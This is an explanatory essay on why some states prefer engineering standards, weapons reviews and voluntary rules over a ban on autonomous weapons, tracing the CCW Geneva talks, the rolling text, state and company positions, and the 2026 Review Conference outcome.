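# Why some states favor regulating AI through engineering standards over prohibition

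## Bans, design standards and weapons reviews: the terms of the dispute

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva, under a United Nations arms treaty, since 2014. They largely accept that the law of war covers them but disagree about what to add to it. Many states want a new treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. So do the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. The United States, several other military powers and some defense companies have argued that it is better to rely on design requirements, testing and each state's own legal checks.

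A prohibition forbids a weapon, or a use of it, however well it is built. An engineering standard sets requirements for how people design, test, document or monitor a system, and a system that meets them may enter service. In a weapons review, a state checks for itself, before fielding a new weapon, whether its forces could use it lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires the protocol's parties to conduct these reviews.

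### Autonomous weapons, old and new

The usual older example of an autonomous weapon is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defense against missiles. Once a sailor switches it to automatic, it detects incoming missiles by radar and fires at them faster than a human gunner could aim. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States explained that the Pentagon meant its definition of an autonomous weapon to cover systems like this one, which navies have used for decades.

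A newer example is an attack drone that flies to an assigned area, searches the ground with a camera and dives on whatever its software classifies as a target, without anyone confirming the choice. Ukrainian military intelligence has described the Russian V2U in roughly these terms. Countries are already developing and using weapons that select and apply force to targets on their own, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

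The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers both the gun and the drone, despite some forty years of computing between them, because it depends on the task people hand over, selecting and engaging targets, however simple or sophisticated the software. The US submission compares this with rockets, where the law applies to how people use them, whether the fuel is solid or liquid. A ban on the whole class would therefore include ship defenses that no navy intends to give up, which partly explains why most proposals sort autonomous weapons into groups.

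The definition of "autonomous weapons" is still in dispute. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on it. In September the Geneva delegations came closer, with a description based on capability. According to a United Nations transcript of their last session, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded that a system counts because of what it can do, whatever purpose its designers had in mind. He also made a distinction that matters for the drone. A weapon falls within the description if soldiers give it a category of target, such as armored vehicles, and it determines which objects in that category to attack. If soldiers instead pick out one particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it, they have chosen the targets themselves.

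### The law of war and the Geneva treaty

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has three rules on attacks that come up whenever governments discuss these weapons. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The rule on precautions in attack requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as attacking at another hour, using a smaller munition or giving a warning.

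The Phalanx rarely raises problems under these rules, because a missile crossing open sea is plainly a military object and few civilians are near it. The drone is a harder case because a tractor may resemble an armored vehicle, the road may be busy, and nobody weighs the risk to bystanders against the target's military value at the moment of attack. The Geneva delegations agree that IHL places duties on states and people, not on machines. Whether using the drone is lawful therefore depends on whether the person who launched it knew enough about how and where it would behave to meet those duties.

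The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. The parties attach protocols to the convention to cover particular kinds of weapon. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they agreed in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons, held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. From 2024 the group worked on a draft known as the rolling text.

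The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice a proposal passes only if no party objects. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 70 parties supported a move to treaty negotiations by September 2026. That would be enough to win a vote among the 128 parties, but Russia blocked consensus by refusing in November, according to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026). Any delegation could also hold back the entire text over a few words, because the experts drafted on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

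The United States sees the consensus rule as a strength. In its submission, it warns that forums that leave out interested states, or that decide by other means, may produce fragmented rules. Governments that tire of waiting can still negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines and cluster munitions, but without the objectors.

### What a rule requires, and whether it binds

A treaty can consist of standards, although much of the public argument treats the two as alternatives. A government that wants to regulate a weapon has to decide whether to forbid it or set conditions for it, and whether the rule will be legally binding or a political commitment. The two choices are independent, and states have used all four combinations.

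| | Legally binding | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibition** | CCW Protocol IV (1995): no use of laser weapons whose designers built them to blind people permanently | The United States' 2022 pledge to conduct no destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground |
| **Engineering standard** | CCW Amended Protocol II (1996): anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must be able to destroy themselves | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023): auditable design methods, testing across the life cycle, a means of switching systems off |

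Both binding examples come from the CCW, so the convention can include either kind of rule. The anti-satellite pledge is worded as absolutely as many treaties, but a later American president could drop it without breaking any law. The Political Declaration, which the United States launched and more than 50 states had endorsed by May 2024, contains ten measures, several of which would read like ordinary engineering requirements in a treaty.

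The best-known American instrument, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, does not fit the table well. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It tells the US military how to develop and field weapons with autonomous functions, and it requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In content, the directive is a set of engineering standards and procedures. American officers must obey it, but other governments cannot demand anything under it, and the US government can rewrite it at will, as President Trump ordered the Pentagon to do in June 2026.

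That same month a Senate committee moved to put much of the directive's approach into statute. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's draft would require a means for operators to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms and records of how a system chose its targets. It would also forbid the use of autonomy or AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft's path through Congress is uncertain, but it shows that the senators were willing to combine a prohibition and design requirements in the same bill.

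In Geneva, the parties deliberately separated the content of the rules from their legal force. They instructed the expert group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so for three years delegates argued over the wording of rules without deciding whether the rules would bind anyone. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) contains prohibitions "in all circumstances", although the document has no legal force of its own. Turkey's delegate agreed to the final report on the understanding that each "must" in it only restated duties a state already had.

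In March 2026, however, Stop Killer Robots asked delegates to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the opening of the chapter on legal reviews, testing and training. The campaign's reason, given in *Box IV* (2026), was that the text should become a legally binding instrument. It did not object there to testing or reviews themselves.

### The two-tier approach

Most current proposals would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. It follows a division in international humanitarian law between weapons that are unlawful by their nature and weapons that are lawful if used properly. The approach has wide support, but its supporters seriously disagree about which weapons to prohibit.

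The United States has its own two-tier text, the Draft Articles of 2023, which it submitted with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The upper tier prohibits autonomous weapons designed to target civilians or spread terror among them, weapons whose attacks would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, and attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. IHL already prohibits nearly all of this, so a state that obeys it would give up little or nothing by agreeing. A drone with a good enough record could always stay in the lower tier.

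The ICRC's August working paper (2026) proposes a different upper tier, a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Better software would not make a drone that hunts soldiers acceptable, because the ICRC objects to the kind of target, whatever the error rate. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. They could not attack a farmhouse occupied by fighters, although it is a lawful target for a human commander.

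Some rules fall between these two positions because they are worded as prohibitions but work like standards. The rolling text, for example, forbids the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires in the circumstances. An engineer can satisfy that rule by making the weapon more predictable, and a commander can satisfy it by using the weapon in an empty stretch of sea. A government that supports "prohibitions" may therefore support rules that better engineering could satisfy.

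### Human judgment and human control

Governments also use competing phrases for the role people should play. Pentagon policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The ICRC and the campaigners use "meaningful human control", a phrase the ICRC put in the title of its statement during the November 2026 conference (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

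In US usage, judgment concerns the quality of a person's decision, while control concerns that person's power over the weapon. The American submission gives two examples to show that a person can have one without the other. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike the system recommends has control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. Conversely, some US Air Force jets carry a system that takes the controls from the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent and returns them afterwards. The pilot loses control for a few seconds, but the aircraft does what the pilot would have wanted.

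The example of an operator who merely pushes a button is a fair objection to the view that a human click makes an attack lawful. It is a weaker objection to the campaigners, who put "meaningful" in front of "control" to exclude that operator. Their concern is blame, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) told delegates in March that real responsibility and accountability are possible only where such control exists. The Pentagon's term, "appropriate", is also difficult because, as Liang notes, the requirement has lacked a clear definition. The United States describes the term as flexible and accepts that less human involvement will be more appropriate in some cases.

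Suppose a commander sends a drone to search twenty square kilometers for two hours. Under the American wording, a commander who knows the area, has sound test results and decides that the attack is worth making may have exercised enough judgment before launch. The campaigners' wording also raises the questions of how large the area may be, how long the search may last and whether anyone can call the drone back.

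The rolling text joined the two phrases as "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures of the second sort, including limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. Delegates were still debating what the joined phrase meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The November 2024 draft prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without such control and judgment. The December 2025 draft kept nearly the same phrase but used it in a requirement, calling control and judgment necessary for compliance with the law and listing ways to achieve them.

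### Which rules bind, and who checks them

Many states and the main advocates of a treaty want both prohibitions and engineering standards. As the experts finished their work, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to keep provisions that would make autonomous weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. These are engineering standards, and the same organization wants a wider ban. It later reported that the adopted version had lost those provisions, along with references to design and development, during a drafting round in which Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. A government can evidently favor design standards at home and still resist them in an international text.

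According to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for any new restriction or prohibition and would let each state decide what form human control takes.

The current dispute is therefore over which rules should be binding and who checks compliance. The drafts so far contain little on verification. States would review their own weapons, and the rolling text only encourages a voluntary exchange of review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the final report should oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Austria, which wants a protocol, warned the same preparatory meeting against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A protocol would only partly address that concern,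 because a binding rule can still leave states to inspect themselves. International inspectors visit the facilities of parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the CCW has no inspectors.

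## Which states and companies prefer standards, and what happened in Geneva in 2026

The governments that oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons differ a good deal in their own statements, though press accounts tend to treat them as one group. The United States and six allies have drafted rules on when a commander may rely on such a weapon. Russia holds that existing law is enough and has offered little to supplement it. India mostly wants more time. A government that opposes a ban without proposing any standards can hardly claim to prefer standards.

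### The American position since 2023

In March 2023 a State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to start negotiating a binding instrument, citing basic disagreements among states. The United States repeated this position to the UN Secretary-General in 2024, adding that the Geneva experts should settle how existing international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons before asking whether the law has gaps.

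American officials wrote that states should go beyond repeating that IHL applies and spell out what each rule requires of the people who use these weapons. They also quoted a 2017 US paper, which argued that autonomous weapons are unusual because designers can think about targeting during development, and that engineers may need to take steps then to reduce civilian casualties. The American submission describes building legal limits into a system's hardware, software and procedures before anyone uses it, a practice that can be called compliance by design, though the submission doesn't use that phrase.

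In 2024 they also blamed some of the disagreement in Geneva on the lack of an agreed description of the weapons. The experts had agreed on one by September 2026, when a meeting was held to prepare the Review Conference, the five-yearly gathering of the CCW's parties. The American delegate there praised them for this and for agreeing on an account of human control and judgment. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate then listed open questions, including when and how states should review a system that someone has modified. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, subgroups on particular technical and legal questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Stanciuc reports that in November it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month earlier.

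Supporters of a treaty can fairly ask what agreement would ever make the time right to negotiate, but there are real open questions. France was willing to start negotiations, though it told the September meeting that experts still had to work on reviews of modified systems, tests, and limits on a system's freedom to change its own mission parameters.

### What the Draft Articles would forbid and require

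The Draft Articles of 2023 are the fullest statement of what the American side would accept. They grew out of a 2022 paper of principles and good practices by the same states except Poland. Their prohibitions, such as those on weapons designed to attack civilians, add little to existing law, so their proposed requirements for commanders are more interesting.

Under the articles, a combatant who relies on a weapon's autonomous functions to identify, select or engage targets must do so in good faith, in light of the information available at the time, and with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function should perform, what alternatives military custom offers, and how urgent the situation is.

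Suppose trials show that an attack drone mistakes one tractor in twenty for an armored vehicle. If a crewed aircraft could do the job an hour later, a commander would have a weak legal case for sending the drone over farmland. If an enemy column is about to enter a town and nothing else is in range, sending the same drone may be lawful. The article on reliance gives test engineers no pass mark because the acceptable error rate depends on the circumstances.

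The articles also apply the three rules on attacks to autonomous weapons. They largely restate the general rules on proportionality and precautions, though they list monitoring the weapon while it operates as a possible precaution. They are more specific on distinction, requiring commanders and operators to intend to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives, or to deny the enemy a location that is itself a military objective. The word "potential" lets a commander send a drone to look for vehicles that nobody has yet seen.

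The wording is weaker in the articles on equipment and training, under which states "should" provide controls and displays that people can readily understand, written guidance, training that covers the limits of the autonomous functions, and rules of engagement that restrict use. Much of this is good practice that a competent military would follow anyway. An opponent of the weapons would point out that a state could do all of it and still send drones to hunt soldiers.

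### Allies, Russia and the states in between

The United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan, three of the United States' co-sponsors, spent 2026 asking for a text everyone could accept. The British delegate told the September meeting that the next mandate should command broad support. South Korea wanted all the major military states in the process, and Japan wanted rules that could win consensus. According to Stanciuc, two European Union diplomats later told Politico that all three had resisted binding rules in November, along with the United States, Turkey and Israel.

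Russia's delegate said in September that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that such weapons greatly help with compliance. He wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Russia would leave the form of human control to each state, so its position includes no standard that engineers could test against. The legal news service JURIST reports that in November Russia cited its 2024 paper, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests.

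India comes closer to the American position. Its ambassador warned against stigmatizing new technology and against any framework that would hold back legitimate research. But the ambassador also proposed that states use the Geneva forum to compare how they carry out the agreed elements at home.

Israel's position is less well documented. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists it among the opponents at the previous Review Conference, with the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and India. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, lists Israel among the states opposing a timetable for a treaty. These accounts show that Israel opposes a binding instrument, but not that it favors any particular standard.

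Several governments want both kinds of rule and disagree mainly about legal form. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments. In October, France and Germany joined a call for a strict negotiating mandate. By the November conference, France spoke of a "hybrid document" and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol, according to Stanciuc. Singapore also hoped for binding rules but doubted that a treaty would work without the states that build and operate the weapons.

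### Voluntary rules outside Geneva

The United States also bases its case for standards on the Political Declaration of 2023, which covers all military uses of AI, from logistics to weapons. The Declaration sets out ten measures, asks the endorsing governments to publish information about how they carry them out, and gives those governments a forum to share methods. It has no inspectors or penalties, and any state can leave.

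The United States has since pulled back from several such voluntary efforts. In 2024 it voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI. In 2025 it voted against a similar one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The 2025 resolution authorized a three-day meeting to exchange views and consider next steps. The American delegation objected that it risked starting down a path toward global governance.

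The third summit in a separate series on responsible military AI took place in February 2026, after a delay noted by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Only 35 of the 85 states present signed the summit's declaration, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. The United Kingdom and South Korea signed, but the United States and China did not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes the training and assistance under the Political Declaration as "previously done" and suggests that the summits take over this work.

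Domestic standards still bind American forces. But the United States, the leading advocate of the argument that voluntary international standards can replace a treaty, has weakened that argument by declining to join some of them.

### What the companies say

Defense companies have no vote in Geneva, but their executives have joined the public debate. Palmer Luckey, who founded Anduril, an American maker of drones and other autonomous systems, argued against a ban in a May 2025 interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*. He said the choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones, and that a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a tank has no moral advantage. According to the program, he also said that all Anduril's weapons have a kill switch, but he did not present this design feature as part of a common standard for all manufacturers.

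Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, wrote in the New York Times in July 2023 that America's adversaries would not pause to debate the merits of military AI, so the United States should build it. This is an argument against restraint in general, and it would apply to a slow, demanding test program almost as much as to a ban.

Helsing, a German company, announced an attack drone called the HX-2 in December 2024 and said that a human operator would stay in or on the loop for critical decisions. "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each decision, and "on the loop" that a person supervises and can step in. The announcement took no position on a treaty.

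All three companies sell to armed forces. A ban could take their products off the market, whereas a standard leaves them on sale and may favor companies that can afford long trials over smaller competitors. This commercial interest does not make Luckey wrong about landmines, but it is a good reason to want test results from someone other than the seller.

### The rolling text and the experts' last week

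In den Bosch, the expert group's chair, introduced the rolling text to move delegations from general statements to wording. It first described the weapons and affirmed that IHL applies to them. It then set out prohibitions, a requirement of human control and judgment with measures to achieve it, steps to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. Engineering standards had a large place in the text because the steps to reduce risk included legal reviews, testing and training.

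Many treaty advocates were willing to build on the text. Brazil told the experts in September 2025 that 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. In August 2026 the ICRC welcomed the latest draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, saying it preserved carefully crafted compromises. Human Rights Watch urged delegates to adopt that draft or a stronger one.

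On Thursday, September 3, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch circulated a revision. The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his reasons for the changes. He had dropped one paragraph, which according to Austria dealt with manufacturing among other things, because he could find no acceptable verb. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, and in den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. He left the matter for a later negotiation.

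He also reworded several paragraphs to allow for differences in national obligations. The United States, for example, has never ratified Additional Protocol I, so the Article 36 duty to review weapons does not bind it as a treaty rule. The American delegate said that two of his concerns, the balance between prohibitions and regulation and the strength of the text as a basis for further work, seemed "well addressed". His remaining concern was whether the text stated the law correctly.

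South Korea and Canada were ready to accept this version unchanged. Switzerland called it the minimum, and Brazil said further dilution would be untenable. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reports that Belgium had warned earlier in the year against a "consensus spree" of deletions.

The deletions continued anyway. On Thursday the Armenian delegate welcomed the text's safeguards on reliability, but by the time the group adopted its report on Friday, those safeguards had been deleted, along with the references to predictability and traceability. Brazil complained the following week that the text also no longer recognized the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. Austria said a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The experts' compromise therefore lost engineering standards as well as prohibitions, although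 it kept the two-tier structure and the passages on human control and judgment.

### The Review Conference, 16 to 21 November

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to the conference asking for a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). In October a wider group of 50 states, led by Ireland, had proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

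Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published a much larger count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to JURIST, the figure includes states that were only open to negotiating an instrument, so the headline overstates support a little. Support was still broad on any count, but the CCW does not decide by majority.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations carried on in informal sessions to get around its veto. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording of the mandate through the week:

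| When | What the draft mandate provided for |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but in square brackets, which mark disputed text; "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
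| Around midnight | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on corridor talk. But the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, gave a similar account of the last change. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he told reporters that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and that delegates had settled on "elaborate".

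Before 2:00, supporters of a treaty had already given up on making it binding, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing. Russia then reportedly refused to accept the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second refusal is odd, since the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Advocates of standards had also used such language for years, and the United States and its allies had put "Prohibitions" in the title of their own Draft Articles.

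The result is a two-year mandate for the expert group to write an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Both the drafting and the choice of form require consensus.

The Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Thöni expected the next two years to establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute,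 which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that states had agreed only to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

The Swiss are right that the task has changed, because the old mandate asked only for "elements" of an instrument and the new one asks for the instrument itself. But the new wording commits the United States to little it had not already accepted, since its 2024 submission read the old mandate as leading to an instrument. Russia and the United States can each still prevent the text from becoming binding.

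### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to seek them outside Geneva, as Canada and others did over landmines in the 1990s. The United States, India and Russia all want to keep the subject in Geneva.

Some supporters of a treaty are also reluctant to leave the CCW. South Africa, which asked for a negotiating mandate, warned in September that moving the talks would deepen divisions. Brazil called the CCW the best path but said that a binding protocol "cannot be indefinitely postponed". Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol, though the conference would probably still have to adopt it by consensus. Panama also proposed that the experts meet for no more than five days if they were only going to repeat the discussions of the past ten years.

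## The arguments for standards over a ban, and the replies

Delegations now have two more years to argue over whether rules on autonomous weapons should be binding, and most of the arguments they will use are old. Those who prefer standards make six arguments: existing law already covers these weapons, a definition based on technology would go out of date, autonomy can spare civilians, nobody could verify a ban, rivals would cheat, and armed forces and companies need freedom to develop. Few people make all six, and some count against an international standard as much as against a ban.

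### What the ICRC would forbid

The force of these arguments depends on what a ban would cover. The broadest proposal was a 2013 draft convention from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaign group founded by academics. It would have outlawed every weapon that can select and engage targets by itself. Groves (2015) attacked the draft in *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.’s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. At the time, the International Committee of the Red Cross had not joined the calls for a ban.

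It has asked for binding rules since 2021, but narrower ones. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) proposes to prohibit two kinds of weapon:

- unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how they work and what they will do, whether because of the design or because of the circumstances of use
- autonomous weapons that people design or use to target human beings directly

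States could keep other autonomous weapons under these limits:

- they attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships
- their users limit how long they operate, over what area and how many targets they engage
- nobody uses them where civilians or civilian objects are present
- a person can supervise them, step in and switch them off in time, as far as this is feasible, and where it is not, they destroy or disable themselves

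Most of the limits in the second list are engineering standards or operating rules. A Phalanx on a warship at sea would meet them. They would let an attack drone hunt tanks in an empty desert, but not over farmland.

Read literally, the ICRC's rule about civilians would forbid a Patriot air defense battery from firing automatically at a missile on its way to a city. The United States counts Patriot among the weapons that have selected and engaged targets for decades, and armies place the batteries near cities to protect the people there. The ICRC presents its limits as close to present practice, but negotiators would probably have to write an exception for air defense.

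### "Not machines"

The United States argues that only people can respect distinction and proportionality, so it is a mistake to ask whether a weapon can. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war adds that weapons need not make legal determinations, even if their software makes factual ones, such as whether to fire. On this view, a drone doesn't need to understand "excessive" any more than a torpedo does, because a commander who sends it over an empty desert, for example, has already made the legal judgment.

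Groves also argues that anyone who claims the law already forbids the whole class of weapons has to show that no lawful use exists. He offers several lawful uses: attacking a tank formation in a desert, a warship far from the shipping lanes, enemy submarines, or enemy aircraft in a zone closed to civilian flights.

The ICRC agrees that the law binds people and bases its own case on that. The person who launches an autonomous weapon does not know which object will set off a strike, or when, or exactly where. That person can judge only at activation, so they have to be satisfied then that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, over the whole area and period, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. If the weapon targets the kind of utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over, the user has to consider families fleeing in trucks of the same shape. The ICRC concludes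 that nobody can make such an assessment without strict limits on targets, time and place.

The two sides start from the same rule but disagree about how much the user must foresee. The American Draft Articles require good faith and due diligence, which is a lower standard.

Lawyers disagree on what counts as one attack. If a weapon makes twenty strikes after a single activation, the ICRC counts each engagement as a separate attack that began at activation. But some states insist on weighing military advantage over an attack as a whole. Suppose a planner expects nineteen strikes on armored vehicles in open country and one on a lone supply truck beside a market, where six civilians will probably die. The market strike looks excessive on its own, but a lawyer might defend it by weighing those deaths against the advantage of destroying the entire column. Engineers cannot build the limit on civilian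 harm into the software until someone decides which calculation the law requires.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic argued in December 2021 that this kind of disagreement is a reason for a treaty. They also pointed out that international humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so it does not cover a police force that buys the same drone. They added that the law mainly regulates the use of weapons, while much of the danger comes from their development and spread. Most governments at the November conference also held that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

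A government that believes the law already binds it should lose little by signing a treaty that repeats the law. The best reply is that negotiators can weaken a duty by restating it badly, as the Geneva chair feared when he refused to write "should", but that is a reason to draft carefully. The argument that the law covers these weapons is correct, but it leaves open what the law requires of the people who use them, and new rules could settle that.

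### Definitions that go out of date

The United States also warns against defining the weapons by "levels" of autonomy or by technical criteria, because progress may make such definitions obsolete. For example, a definition based on the targeting software of 2012 would probably not have covered the trained image classifiers that guide attack drones now.

But hardly anyone in Geneva proposes such a definition. The Pentagon, the ICRC and the Geneva experts all describe the weapons by function, and a rule based on function can last a long time. In 1907 states agreed that contact mines at sea must become harmless once their user loses control of them, and an engineer today could easily apply that rule to a drone. The ICRC calls its approach to weapons "effects-based", meaning that it considers what a weapon does, or foreseeably will do, to civilians and combatants.

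The American warning does apply to one passage in the ICRC's own proposal, which lists weapons that incorporate machine learning as examples of weapons likely to be unpredictable. Elsewhere the paper raises a narrower concern about software that keeps learning after activation. Engineers can train a classifier and freeze it before launch, so it will not change in flight, though its mistakes may still be hard to explain. A treaty that treated all machine learning as suspect would cover drones that perform well in trials and tie the law to one generation of software.

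Definitions by function have a different weakness at their boundary. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen, as well as software that recommends targets to people. A state could therefore take its drone outside the definition by adding a screen on which an operator approves each strike within two seconds. This problem has little to do with technical progress, and a better rule on human judgment would help more than a better definition.

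Engineering standards are more likely than prohibitions to become outdated, because they have to specify what engineers measure and how. The risk of rules becoming outdated is therefore not a reason to prefer standards.

### Fewer civilian deaths per strike

The strongest moral argument for standards is that a ban might lead to more deaths. The United States says that new prohibitions could hold back "smart" weapons while favoring "dumb" ones that are more dangerous to civilians. It says that software might identify targets more reliably by combining several sensors, or direct a small charge at one part of a target instead of destroying the whole. A commander with better information and faster defenses might also be able to wait before striking back.

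Groves cites Brimstone, a British anti-armor missile that searches for targets in flight and strikes only vehicles that match an armored signature, ignoring cars and buses. He adds that machines do not shoot out of fear or rage. The United States suggests that the law may encourage autonomous weapons when they are more precise and put civilians at less risk.

That "when" carries a good deal. The ICRC points out that in war an enemy tries to hack, jam and deceive the sensors, so a system is less reliable there than in peacetime. But suppose the gain in accuracy is real. It still doesn't settle how many civilians will be harmed, as some invented figures show:

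| | Strikes | Share that harm civilians | Harmful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing weapons | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Autonomous weapons, same number of strikes | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Autonomous weapons, three times as many strikes | 3,000 | 5% | 150 |

The number of harmful strikes is the number of strikes multiplied by the rate of harm. If the rate halves but an army doubles its strikes, the benefit disappears, and if it triples them, it does more harm than before. An increase is plausible because drones are cheap and using them puts no pilots at risk. The law sets no limit on the total, since proportionality applies to each attack, so every strike could be lawful.

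An advocate of autonomy can reasonably reply that the extra 2,000 strikes presumably hit military targets and may shorten the war, and that an army without the new weapon might have fired 3,000 of the old ones, with 300 harmful strikes. The weapon's net effect depends on how the army would have fought without it, and neither the United States nor the ICRC estimates that.

The contrast between smart and dumb weapons also leaves out guided weapons whose targets a person chooses. If 6% of 1,000 such strikes harmed civilians, that would be 60 strikes, fewer than with either the old weapons or the enlarged autonomous campaign. A ban on autonomous weapons would still allow these guided weapons. The ICRC adds that the rule on precautions may already require a commander to use one if doing so is feasible and would let someone stop the strike or warn the people below.

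The humanitarian argument is therefore strong against ICRAC's total ban, which would have prohibited Brimstone and perhaps the Phalanx. The ICRC's rules would let an army keep using such weapons against tanks and missiles, away from civilians. Infantry is the hard case, because an army that may not send autonomous drones to hunt soldiers might shell their trench instead and hit the village behind it. A drone with an operator could avoid that, but jamming can cut its radio link, which is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy.

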